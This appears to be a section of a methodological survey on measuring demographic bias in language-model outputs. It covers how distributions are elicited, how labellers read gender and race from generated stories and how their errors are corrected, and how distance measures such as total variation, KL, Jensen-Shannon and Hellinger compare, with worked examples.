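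This limits comparisons over time. Because the original GPT-3 was a base model, its next-word probabilities were probably a fair guide to the text it would write, but a present-day assistant's may not be. The pattern also has exceptions. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), Centaur-70B, a model trained to predict human behaviour, ranked second when researchers aggregated its individual answers and last when it stated the distributions itself.

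### Models that know the target and miss it

In a survey test, a model can miss the target distribution because it doesn't know what people think. Researchers can rule out this cause by stating the target in the prompt. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" 49% of the time and got "0" nearly every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved the same way at the highest temperature its developer allows.

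Across five such tasks, Jang and colleagues measured a mean TV of 0.52 when the model sampled and 0.03 when it described the distribution. To describe the distribution, the model only had to repeat numbers from the prompt. Their test on 100 opinion questions is better evidence of knowledge, since the prompt did not contain the answer. In that test, TV was 0.22 for stated distributions and 0.46 for the combined answers of 100 simulated people.

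Newer models have done little better. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 random processes to imitate, drew 100 outputs for each, and tested statistically whether the outputs could plausibly have come from the right distribution. A genuine random number generator passes every time. GPT-5.4 passed on 15% of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%, and the best model, Nemotron 3 Super, on 33%. With only two outputs per problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 98%, which shows that a few plausible answers reveal little about a distribution. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose one particular server in only about 0.1% of 1,024 calls.

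Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, ran the version of this test closest to a bias measurement. They asked six models for 1,000 descriptions of a person in a coat, one per call, and gave US census shares in the prompt as targets. The target for men was 49.5%. GPT-4o produced 75.0% men and Llama 4 Scout produced 2.8%, for total variation distances of 0.26 and 0.47. None of the people GPT-4o described were Hispanic, although the target was 20%. A user who writes the desired shares into a prompt to correct a skew may therefore get a different skew.

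Models match a requested distribution more closely when they give many answers in one reply, because they can compensate for their earlier answers. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers at a time, the first was as one-sided as when they asked for only one, and the second tended to compensate for it. With ten answers per reply, the average came close to the requested share, but the replies varied too little. Asked for "1" with probability 0.15, most models wrote exactly one "1" in nearly every set of ten, while random sampling would often give none, two or three. Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast between separate calls and single replies in 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Ten of the models failed on all 15 distributions tested when each number came from a separate call, but the best model passed on 40% of them when all 1,000 numbers came in one reply. A gender-balanced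 list of nurses is therefore weak evidence that separate stories about nurses would be balanced.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) showed in *Sample What You Say* that training can reduce the problem. They rewarded a small Qwen model for answers it had been giving too rarely and penalised those it had been giving too often. On new prompts of the kinds used in training, this removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what chance alone would produce. Before this training, the model could name the type of distribution and its parameters but often listed the wrong probabilities. A stated distribution therefore isn't always reliable, even as a measure of the model's knowledge.

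### Option order and labels

Any method that offers a list of options also measures how the model reacts to the list. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on the same questions, presented as multiple choice, agreement scales and open questions. The format changed the measured bias and sometimes reversed rankings. In one item, a boy is afraid of failing maths and a girl finds the class too easy. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" when that was an option and answered "the boy" when it replied freely.

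The order of the options also matters. Yang and Zhang asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between two words with equal probability. Averaged over 11 pairs, it chose one particular word in the pair 75.5% of the time when that word came first and 62.6% when it came second. In other tests, the bias is toward a label such as "A" rather than a position in the list, and *GYROval* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about which of the two matters more.

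Option order can have little effect on strong models when questions have a right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that shuffling the options in a law school admission test made no significant difference to accuracy. This result does not apply to questions about attributes such as gender, because they have no right answer to outweigh a model's tendency to pick options in certain positions.

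The usual remedy for the effect of option order is to shuffle the options. Suppose a model says that a nurse is a woman 95% of the time when "woman" is the first option and 70% of the time when it is second. TV from equal shares is 0.45 with the first order and 0.20 with the second. Using each order for half of the calls gives 82.5% women and a TV of 0.325. With more than two options, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) rotates the list so that every option appears once in every position. According to *GYROval*, shuffling is the only workable remedy for a hosted model that returns only text.

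Shuffling the options can also hide a model's failure to consider their content. A model that always picks the first option will choose "woman" in exactly half of the shuffled calls and get a bias score of zero when compared with equal shares. Researchers should therefore report the results for each order as well as the average. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* counts how many questions get a different answer when the order of the options changes, and a high count would expose such a model.

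Jang and colleagues used shuffling instead to make a model's answers more varied. They varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona between calls, which cut TV on their opinion questions from 0.46 to 0.36. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans also followed the real gap more closely, so the added variety was not just noise. Real users also word their requests differently from one another, so a score from a single fixed prompt may exaggerate how uniform the answers are in practice.

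Researchers with access to token probabilities can correct for label bias directly. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) averages each label's log-probability over about 100 questions on which each label is correct equally often, then subtracts that average from the label's log-probability on each remaining question. On one set of yes-or-no reading questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59% to 88% and cut the TV between its answers and an even split from 0.41 to about 0.01. Only about 10% of corrections kept most of their benefit when applied to another model or prompt format, and 22% did when applied to another dataset.

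If "A" means "woman" in every question, subtracting the average for "A" removes the model's preference for women along with its preference for the letter. The correction avoids this only if the researcher also varies which category each letter stands for.

### Temperature and truncated sampling

Decoding settings determine how a model's probabilities turn into text. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens before drawing one. For example, top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p.

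Suppose the next word in a story about a nurse is "she" with probability 0.70, "he" with probability 0.25 and "they" with probability 0.05. The table shows how different settings change these probabilities and their total variation distance (TV) from an equal split between the three words.

| Setting | she | he | they | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
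| Temperature 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.11 | under 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Top-k of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Top-p sampling removes "they" because "she" and "he" already cover 95% of the probability. Taking more samples at that setting would never show that the model gives "they" any probability.

Lowering the temperature can reduce the larger group's share. Suppose a model names a nurse Sarah, Emma or Maria with probability 0.2 each and James with probability 0.4. At temperature 1, 60% of the nurses are women. At temperature 0.5 the share falls to 43%, and at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, every nurse is named James. This happens because temperature acts on individual tokens, so a group whose probability is spread over many tokens can lose share to one whose probability is concentrated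 on a few.

Raising the temperature can make answers more varied, but it does not reliably produce the right shares. Abaskohi and colleagues found that Nemotron 3 Super passed about 5% of problems at temperature 0.1 and 40% at 1.2. For some of Jang and colleagues' prompts, however, GPT-4o's first choice was more than a million times as probable as its second. A 70 to 30 split would then require a temperature of about 17, but the provider allows at most 2. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 on Qwen3 models, but the models still failed the statistical tests and increasingly broke the required answer format. Even when Arabi and colleagues used the target distribution to choose the best temperature for each task, they removed only 19% of the error.

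### Matching the method to the use

No method recovers a single true distribution, so it makes sense to elicit answers in the way the model will be used. For a chatbot that writes stories, this means sampling whole stories independently, with the product's own instructions, temperature and truncation settings, and with reasoning on if users will have it on. For a tool that invents 50 patients at a time, the researcher should request batches of 50 and check how much the batches differ. If software reads a single letter from the model, token probabilities are suitable as long as the options appear in the order the software uses. Stated distributions suit an assistant that answers questions about statistics, but they are a poor substitute for samples in any other case. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that the gap between stated probabilities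 and samples undermines any system that uses stated probabilities to predict a model's outputs.

A model used for several purposes needs more than one measure of bias. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of the genders that models associate with 62 kinds of place, combines 30 answers per place with the token probabilities of gendered words and an analysis of generated stories. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports the token probabilities of pronouns and the share of ten shuffled generations in which a model chooses each one.

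The method used to get the distribution belongs next to the score, along with the exact prompt, the model version, the number of calls, the decoding settings, the order of any options and whether the model reasoned first. A TV of 0.4 computed from separate stories measures something different from a TV of 0.4 computed from stated percentages, and a reader can't tell which it is from the number alone.

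## Reading the attribute from generated text

Token probabilities and stated percentages are already sorted into categories, but generated stories have to be labeled. After sampling 100 stories about nurses, a researcher must decide whether each nurse is a woman, a man, non-binary or of no stated gender. The output distribution is a count of these labels, so labeling errors affect the bias score.

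### Word lists, classifiers and language models as judges

The simplest labeller counts words from a list, such as "she", "he", "Ms" and "mother", and assigns each story to the gender with more matches. This takes little compute and is easy to check, but it also counts the pronouns of other characters, such as the patients in a story about a nurse. Researchers therefore often add coreference resolution, which works out which words refer to the same character. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) took the character with the most mentions as the protagonist and used only that character's pronouns.

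Pronouns don't indicate the narrator's gender in most first-person stories. Even in the third person, "they" is ambiguous because it can refer to a non-binary person, someone whose gender the story leaves open, or a group. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-written animal stories, used separate labels for neutral pronouns and for animals that the story only named, and checked those stories by hand.

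A trained classifier learns from examples whose labels are known. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* used one that predicts gender from the main character's name, which works for first-person text and avoids having to decide which character a pronoun refers to. It discarded only names that scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so a name that leans slightly towards one gender counts as much as one that almost always belongs to it. Because the classifier has only two categories, it gives every non-binary character a wrong label or none.

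Name classifiers also make more mistakes for some groups than for others. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three commercial tools on 11,999 marathon runners who had reported their own gender. Without information about nationality, Gender API correctly labelled 94.9% of the men but only 87.7% of the women, so a group that was half women appeared to be 46% women. Its error rate was 18.6% for Asian runners and 2.4% for European ones. One reason is that some Chinese names used mainly for girls have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet as names used mainly for boys, even though their characters differ.

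A language model used as a judge can use the whole story, including names, pronouns, family roles and who is speaking. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) gave Llama 3 70B each story with a statement to assess, such as that the doctor is a woman, uses she/her pronouns or has a traditionally feminine name. It then used the probability that Llama assigned to the statement being true.

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, found that general-purpose models did worse on under-represented groups such as non-binary characters, so they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 150 hand-labelled examples. On a test set of 4,600 texts, the fine-tuned model extracted gender labels with 98.0% precision and 97.0% recall.

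A judge may also guess an attribute that the text doesn't state. Kotek and colleagues found that language models tend to link an ambiguous pronoun to the occupation stereotypically associated with that gender. A judge with the same tendency would label a nurse of unstated gender as a woman, and part of the measured skew would come from the judge. Researchers can reduce this risk by telling the judge to use only explicit evidence, as Zheng and colleagues did for AP-Bench, but this leaves more stories without a label.

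### Inferring race from names

Stories often name a character without mentioning race, so evaluators may try to infer race from the name. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, studied this practice for American authors of scientific papers. In the 2010 census, 92% of people with the surname Washington were Black, while those named Lee were 44% Asian, 37% White and 17% Black. A common rule assigns a race only when at least 90% of people with a name share it, and drops everyone else. With this rule, every method they tested severely undercounted Black authors, because Black and White Americans share many names and few names are distinctively Black.

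They recommend fractional counting instead, in which each author named Lee counts as 0.44 of an Asian author, 0.37 of a White author, and so on. Shieh and colleagues applied this method to generated stories. Because 90.9% of the responses gave no surname, they had to rely on first names, and they took the racial shares for each name mainly from records of 27 million Florida voters.

Fractional counting makes sense for real authors because the Lees in a large database may have a similar racial makeup to the Lees in the census. A fictional character doesn't come from any such population. In the mortgage records that Kozlowski and colleagues used for first names, 77% of people named Doris were White and 13.5% were Black. If a model wrote ten stories about a Black woman named Doris and never stated her race, fractional counting would record 1.35 Black characters and 7.7 White ones. Fractional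 counting would therefore reward a model for giving Black characters stereotypically Black names, since those names would raise its count of Black characters.

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that researchers should stop using names as a proxy for race or gender. They cite a test on nearly 20,000 authors in which name-based tools misclassified people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African 55% to 75% of the time, compared with under 10% for people who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. They accept that names may be a better guide to how others perceive a person than to how that person identifies. This matters for fiction, where researchers can't ask a character how they identify and may want to measure the reader's impression anyway. Even then, they should report the result as the race that a name suggests,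 not as the character's race.

Nationality is also an unreliable guide to ethnicity. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) instructed its judge to return only explicitly mentioned attributes, but then derived ethnicity partly from the predominant population of a character's country. This assigns characters to their country's majority group unless the story says otherwise.

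### The mapped-output rate

With any method, some outputs will have no label, because the story doesn't reveal the attribute, the labeller misses it, or the model refuses to write the story. The *mapped-output rate* is the share of outputs from which a category of the attribute can be read. Many studies drop outputs without a label and calculate the distribution from the rest, which can give very different models the same score.

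The table shows three hypothetical models that each received 100 requests for a story about a nurse. The target is equal shares of women and men. In the last column, "unlabelled" counts as a third category with a target of zero.

| Model | Women | Men | Unlabelled | Mapped-output rate | TV, labelled stories only | TV with "unlabelled" category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
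| B | 18 | 2 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

If the researcher drops the unlabelled stories, models A and B get the same score, although the nurse is female in 90% of A's stories and only 18% of B's. Adding "unlabelled" as a third category gives A and B different scores, but B and C then get the same score, even though B's labelled nurses are mostly women and C's are evenly split. B and C match because "unlabelled" is the only category above its target in both models, so TV equals the unlabelled share regardless of how the other stories divide.

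Adding the extra category also means counting every unlabelled story as an error. That may be reasonable for refusals, but *Neutrality Bites* points out that neutral language is sometimes desirable. A researcher could set a target above zero for unlabelled stories, but would then have to justify that number too. Reporting the mapped-output rate next to the score for labelled stories avoids both problems, especially if refusals are counted separately from stories that leave the attribute unspecified.

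Zheng and colleagues reported the mapped-output rate, which is the share of outputs that could be labelled, and also tested the effect of counting unlabelled outputs. For prompts that asked for demographic details, the median rate ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 across models and attributes, but the lowest rate for a single combination of prompt and attribute was 0.033, or one labelled output in 30. When they added an unlabelled category with a target of zero, only GPT-5.6 and Llama 4 Maverick swapped places in the ranking. Counting unlabelled outputs could matter much more when the rates are lower.

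A lower mapped-output rate also leaves more uncertainty about the distribution over all outputs. In *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, a version of GPT-2 wrote 9,796 stories averaging about 37 tokens. The pipeline labelled 2,078 protagonists as female and 3,619 as male, for a mapped-output rate of 58%. Women were 36% of the labelled protagonists. If every unlabelled protagonist was also either female or male, the share of women among all protagonists could be anywhere from 21% to 63%.

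Keeping only high-confidence labels lowers the mapped-output rate further. When Sebo and colleagues accepted only NamSor predictions with at least 90% confidence, the error rate among labelled names fell from 4.8% to 1.1%. NamSor was the most accurate of the three tools they tested. But about 21% of names then had no label, and these were probably not a random selection, since the tools did much worse on Asian names.

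### Correcting for labelling errors

A labeller that is right most of the time can still distort the distribution if it makes more mistakes in one category than in another. Let p be the true share of women, a0 the labeller's accuracy on women and a1 its accuracy on men. The share labelled as women consists of the women it labels correctly and the men it labels wrongly:

observed share = p × a0 + (1 − p) × (1 − a1)

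Suppose half of the characters are women, and the labeller is right for 99% of women and 90% of men. The observed share is 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.545. A perfectly balanced model therefore gets a TV of 0.045 from equal shares, apart from any sampling error. Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (observed share − (1 − a1)) / (a0 + a1 − 1)

In the example, this is (0.545 − 0.10) / 0.89 = 0.50, the true share.

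The size of the error depends on the true share, as the table shows for the same labeller.

| True share of women | Observed share | True TV from equal shares | Observed TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.189 | 0.40 | 0.311 |
| 0.50 | 0.545 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.90 | 0.901 | 0.40 | 0.401 |

The labeller is almost exactly right for nurses but makes a model look much less skewed for carpenters. It can also reverse the ranking of two models, because a model with 45% women would have an observed share of 50.05% and look more balanced than a model with exactly 50%.

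Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, showed how large this problem can be for image generators. They paid people to label about 9,000 faces each from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, and compared these labels with those of automatic classifiers. According to the human labels, 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces were female. A classifier that was about 97% accurate on average (94.7% for women and 98.3% for men) put the share at about 61%, a relative error of 4.98%. The correction raised the estimate to 63.8% and reduced the relative error to 0.62%.

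These percentages are errors relative to the share of women. The error is larger relative to the bias score, since TV from equal shares falls from 0.142 to about 0.11. The least accurate gender classifier gave a share of 53.2%, which made a clearly skewed generator look nearly balanced. Even CLIP, an image model that was 98.7% accurate on average, had a relative error of 9.14% for one Stable Diffusion prompt. Most faces for that prompt were male, so the few men CLIP mislabelled as women noticeably increased the small share of women.

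Teo and colleagues then looked at earlier papers that had reported fairer generators, with relative improvements of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%. All three were smaller than 4.98%, the smallest error the team had measured for the two face generators. The improvements may still be real, because a labeller with the same accuracies on two generators shrinks the difference between their shares but doesn't reverse it. But the papers included no check that the accuracies were the same.

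### Corrections for language-model judges

The formula comes from medical statistics. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. The algebra also holds if the two labels are "woman" and "man".

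Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, it brought the estimated win rates of all six models closer to those based on human votes. The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate on the hand-labelled sample and the full set of outputs, but the two can have different shares of each label. A researcher can therefore check a labeller on a sample with equal numbers of women and men and use the results to correct a set that is 90% women.

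They also provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's measured accuracies. Suppose the true share is 0.50, and a researcher labels 200 stories by hand and has a judge label an unlimited number. Their variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 percentage points either side of the estimate for a judge with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.90, and about 9 points for one with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.70. Counting only the 200 hand-labelled stories would give about 7 points, so using the weaker judge makes the interval wider than using no judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on the human labels alone, but reading a character's gender is usually an easier task.

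The correction becomes unstable when a0 + a1 − 1 is small, because it divides by that number. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found values as low as 0.094 when Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions. Dividing by 0.094 would multiply any error in the observed share by more than ten. For Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to the same questions, the value was 0.382, so a judge's accuracy can depend on which model it is judging. In one comparison of the two models, using accuracies measured on one for both gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

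No correction can recover a category that the labeller never assigns. If a labeller never outputs "non-binary", the measured number of non-binary characters will be zero however many there are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a judge reported no defects in one set of conversations with transaction agents, and concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

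### Validating a labeller

To validate a labeller, people should label a sample of outputs from the model being scored, without seeing the machine's labels. They need an option for stories that don't reveal the attribute, so that the researcher can check whether the labeller leaves the right stories unlabelled. Teo and colleagues found that accuracy on real photographs was close enough to accuracy on generated faces for their correction to work, but Fiedler's results are a reason not to assume the same for text. Comparing two models requires a hand-labelled sample from each.

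Papers should report accuracy for each category, since the correction needs a0 and a1 separately. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* reports only the overall accuracy of its name classifier, which was 98.77% on 3,000 hand-labelled stories. If 80% of those stories were about women, the classifier could have labelled every woman correctly and still mislabelled about 6% of the men. For an occupation whose stories were split evenly between women and men, it would then label about 53% of the characters as women.

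A random sample may contain too few members of the smaller category to measure the labeller's accuracy on them. Among 200 nurse stories, only about 20 would be about men, so one extra mistake would lower the measured accuracy on men by five percentage points. The researcher can add stories about men in other occupations, provided the labeller is about equally accurate on them. For attributes with more than two categories, the researcher needs a table of how often the labeller gives each label to characters in each true category. This shows, for example, whether it mistakes non-binary characters for women or leaves them unlabelled.

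## Choosing the distance measure

Once the stories have labels, a researcher has two lists of shares, one for the output and one for the target, and needs a single number for the gap between them. Total variation distance (TV) is one way to get it. All common measures give zero when the lists are identical, but they weigh mismatches differently, so two measures can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

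### The main measures

In the formulas below, P is the output distribution, Q is the target distribution and k is the number of categories.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference per category:

MAE(P, Q) = (1/k) Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

An MAE of 0.1 means that the model's shares differ from the target shares by 10 percentage points on average. For a given set of k categories, MAE equals 2/k times TV, so the two rank models the same way. Unlike TV, MAE falls when a researcher adds categories that hardly ever occur. If the nurse example gains a non-binary category with a share of zero in both the output and the target, MAE drops from 0.40 to 0.27 while TV stays at 0.40.

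The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares shares by division instead of subtraction:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

KL takes the logarithm of how many times more common each category is in P than in Q, then averages these logarithms over answers drawn from P. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result. For the nurse stories and a target of equal shares, KL is 0.37 with the model as P and 0.51 with the target as P.

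The order of the two distributions matters most when a share is zero. A category missing from the first distribution adds nothing to the sum, but one missing only from the second makes the sum infinite. KL(model ‖ target) is therefore infinite when the model produces something the target excludes, such as a Black veterinarian when asked for a white one. KL(target ‖ model) is infinite when the model never produces a category the target includes.

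The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between the model and the target, then draws one answer from the one chosen. The JS divergence is the amount of information that the answer gives about which one it came from. It runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms, and from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69, with natural logarithms. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses the square root of the divergence, which is called the JS distance. These variants give very different numbers for the same 100 nurse stories. The JS divergence is 0.10 with natural logarithms and 0.15 with base 2, and the corresponding JS distances are 0.32 and 0.38.

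The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the shares:

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ (√P(i) − √Q(i))²)

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of shares, which magnifies differences near zero. After taking square roots, the gap between 0 and 0.04 is about seven times as large as the gap between 0.50 and 0.54. *FairPy* (2023), a toolkit for detecting bias, uses this distance to compare a model's predictions for a text about men with its predictions for the same text about women. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) leaves out the factor of ½, which raises the maximum from 1 to √2, and notes that other authors use the squared distance.

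The Wasserstein distance (more precisely, Wasserstein-1) applies to categories with an order, such as age bands. It uses cumulative shares, where F(j) is the combined share of categories 1 to j:

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(j) − F_Q(j)|, summed over j from 1 to k − 1

The result is the average number of steps each answer would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

The table summarises the measures, with scores for the nurse stories against equal shares.

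| Measure | Range | Symmetric | Effect of a zero share | Nurse stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0 to 1 | Yes | None | 0.40 |
| MAE | 0 to 2/k | Yes | None | 0.40 |
| KL(model ‖ target) | 0 to infinity | No | Infinite if only the target's share is zero | 0.37 |
| KL(target ‖ model) | 0 to infinity | No | Infinite if only the model's share is zero | 0.51 |
| JS divergence, base 2 | 0 to 1 | Yes | Stays finite | 0.15 |
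| Hellinger | 0 to 1 | Yes | Stays finite | 0.32 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0 to k − 1 | Yes | None | 0.40 |

### Converting between measures

A score on one measure limits what the others can be. Gibbs and Su collected the main inequalities. For natural logarithms, the version of the Hellinger distance given above, and ordered categories one step apart, they are:

- 2 × TV² ≤ KL, in either direction
- H² ≤ TV ≤ √2 × H
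- 2 × H² ≤ KL
- TV ≤ W ≤ (k − 1) × TV

The first inequality helps in interpreting papers that report only KL. Even a small KL divergence of 0.02 allows a TV of up to 0.10, at which one answer in ten would have to change to match the target. The inequality gives no upper limit on KL, because a distribution can be very close to the target in TV and still have an infinite KL divergence.

For small gaps, KL grows roughly with the square of the difference, so it makes small mismatches look tiny compared with moderate ones. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of datasets for testing models, compares the groups in the HolisticBias dataset with population shares. It reports a KL divergence of 0.0003 for gender and 0.0707 for religion, which is more than 200 times as large. The same shares give TVs of 0.012 and 0.186, so on that measure the gap for religion is only about 16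 times as large. The survey calls the religion result "moderate bias", but a reader might not guess from 0.0707 alone that Christians are 44% of the dataset and 63% of the population.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose a researcher scores stories about an occupation whose workers are 96% men and 4% women, and uses those shares as the target. Model X writes only about men. Model Y writes about men 80% of the time and women 20%.

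| Measure | Model X (100% men) | Model Y (80% men) | Closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV and MAE | 0.04 | 0.16 | X |
| KL(model ‖ target) | 0.04 | 0.18 | X |
| JS divergence, base 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | X |
| Hellinger | 0.14 | 0.18 | X |
| KL(target ‖ model) | Infinite | 0.11 | Y |

X is closer to the target than Y under TV, because only 4 of its 100 stories would have to change to match the target, compared with 16 of Y's. This ranking suits someone who needs an accurate overall set of characters, such as a planner simulating a workforce who wants as few surplus or missing workers as possible. Y has five times as many women as the target, which would distort any result that depends on their number.

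KL(target ‖ model) favours Y because Y includes every group in the target. This ranking suits someone worried about erasure, because X's stories never include a woman in the occupation. Ratio measures, such as the one behind the four-fifths rule in American employment law, also give X the worst possible score.

The Hellinger distance gives an intermediate result. X still has the lower score, but Y's score is only 1.3 times X's, compared with four times for TV, because taking square roots gives more weight to the missing 4%.

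An infinite score is hard to use. It can't be averaged with the scores for other occupations, and it doesn't distinguish X from a much worse model that writes only about women, which also gets an infinite score. A sample can also contain no women by chance, which makes the score infinite even if the model sometimes writes about them.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces zero shares with small positive ones. The result then depends on how small those values are. If the researcher gives women a share of 1% in X's output, KL(target ‖ model) becomes 0.03 and X looks much better than Y. With a share of 0.1%, X scores 0.11, almost exactly Y's score. With a share of one in a million, X scores 0.38 and looks much worse.

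Another common method, adding one to the count of every category, makes the score depend on the sample size. X would score 0.03 with 100 stories and 0.20 with 10,000, although neither sample contains a woman. Y would score between 0.11 and 0.12 at both sample sizes, so collecting more stories would reverse the ranking. A researcher worried about missing groups can avoid this problem by reporting TV and listing the categories that never appeared.

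Two models that omit the same groups can also have the same TV but different KL. Gibbs and Su give an example with ten categories, which could stand for ten nationalities, and a target of equal shares. Five categories are empty in both distributions. In the first distribution, one of the other categories has 60% and four have 10% each. In the second, all five have 20%. TV is 0.5 for both, because half of the answers would have to move to the empty categories. KL(model ‖ target) is 1.08 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Someone who wants to know whether one nationality dominates would therefore learn more from KL, or from the largest share.

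### The number of categories and normalisation

When the target is equal shares, a model gets the worst possible score if it puts every answer in one category. That score depends on the number of categories, k. It is (k − 1)/k for TV and 2(k − 1)/k² for MAE. The table shows these scores.

| Number of categories | TV | MAE | KL(model ‖ target) | JS divergence, natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
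| 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.61 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 1.95 | 0.48 |

As the number of categories rises, the same complete failure gets a worse TV score and a better MAE score. An MAE of 0.32 is the worst possible result for five age bands, but an 82 to 18 gender split gets the same score. Averaging MAE across attributes would therefore give those with more categories too little influence.

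*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which introduced the HELM benchmark, gave an early statement of the maximum for TV but doesn't divide its scores by it. A score of 0.5 is therefore the maximum for HELM's two genders, reached when only one appears, but three quarters of the maximum for its three racial groups. The same maximums apply to its stereotype score, which uses only the outputs that mention a given profession.

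The word lists also affect what counts as zero bias. For race, HELM uses lists of 20 Asian, 20 White and 16 Hispanic surnames, with no list for Black people. A model that used every surname on the lists equally often would score 0.05, because the Hispanic list is shorter.

Dividing each attribute's score by its maximum, which is called *normalisation*, makes scores for different attributes more comparable. The result is the same whether the original score is TV or MAE. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) normalise TV this way in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*. They attached a photo of a supposed user to a request for a story about an imaginary person, then checked whether traits such as being an engineer appeared equally often in stories for users of each gender or race.

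On the normalised scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for the two genders and 16.8 for the seven racial groups. Without normalisation the scores would have been 7.3 and 14.4, and GPT-5 would have seemed to respond about twice as strongly to race as to gender. For InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, normalisation widened the gap between gender and race. Its normalised scores were 48.0 for gender and 26.5 for race, but its raw scores would have been almost equal, at 24.0 and 22.7.

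Putting scores on the same scale does not make equal scores equally serious. Hirota and colleagues also applied their formula to exam questions, dividing each group's accuracy by the sum of all groups' accuracies. If a model answered 80% of questions correctly for men and 60% for women, it would score 14.3, about the same as GPT-5's gender score for stories. Most people would probably consider a 20-point gap in accuracy a much bigger problem than a moderate difference in fictional characters' jobs.

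Normalisation also works less well when the target is uneven. The maximum TV is 1 minus the smallest target share, which a model reaches by putting everything in the rarest category. With a target of 96% men and 4% women, the maximum is 0.96. Model X gives the target's most common answer every time, yet its normalised score is still only 0.04, because its TV of 0.04 is divided by a number close to 1.

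Comparing bias across attributes can go wrong without normalisation, as in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* by Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025). They used four models that match images with text to find the 100 faces that best fitted each of a range of healthcare jobs. They measured the JS divergence from equal shares for two genders, three age bands and seven racial groups, and concluded that age bias was dominant. They give ln 2, or 0.69, as the upper limit for all three attributes, but the highest possible divergence from equal shares is 0.22 for gender, 0.32 for age and 0.48 for race.

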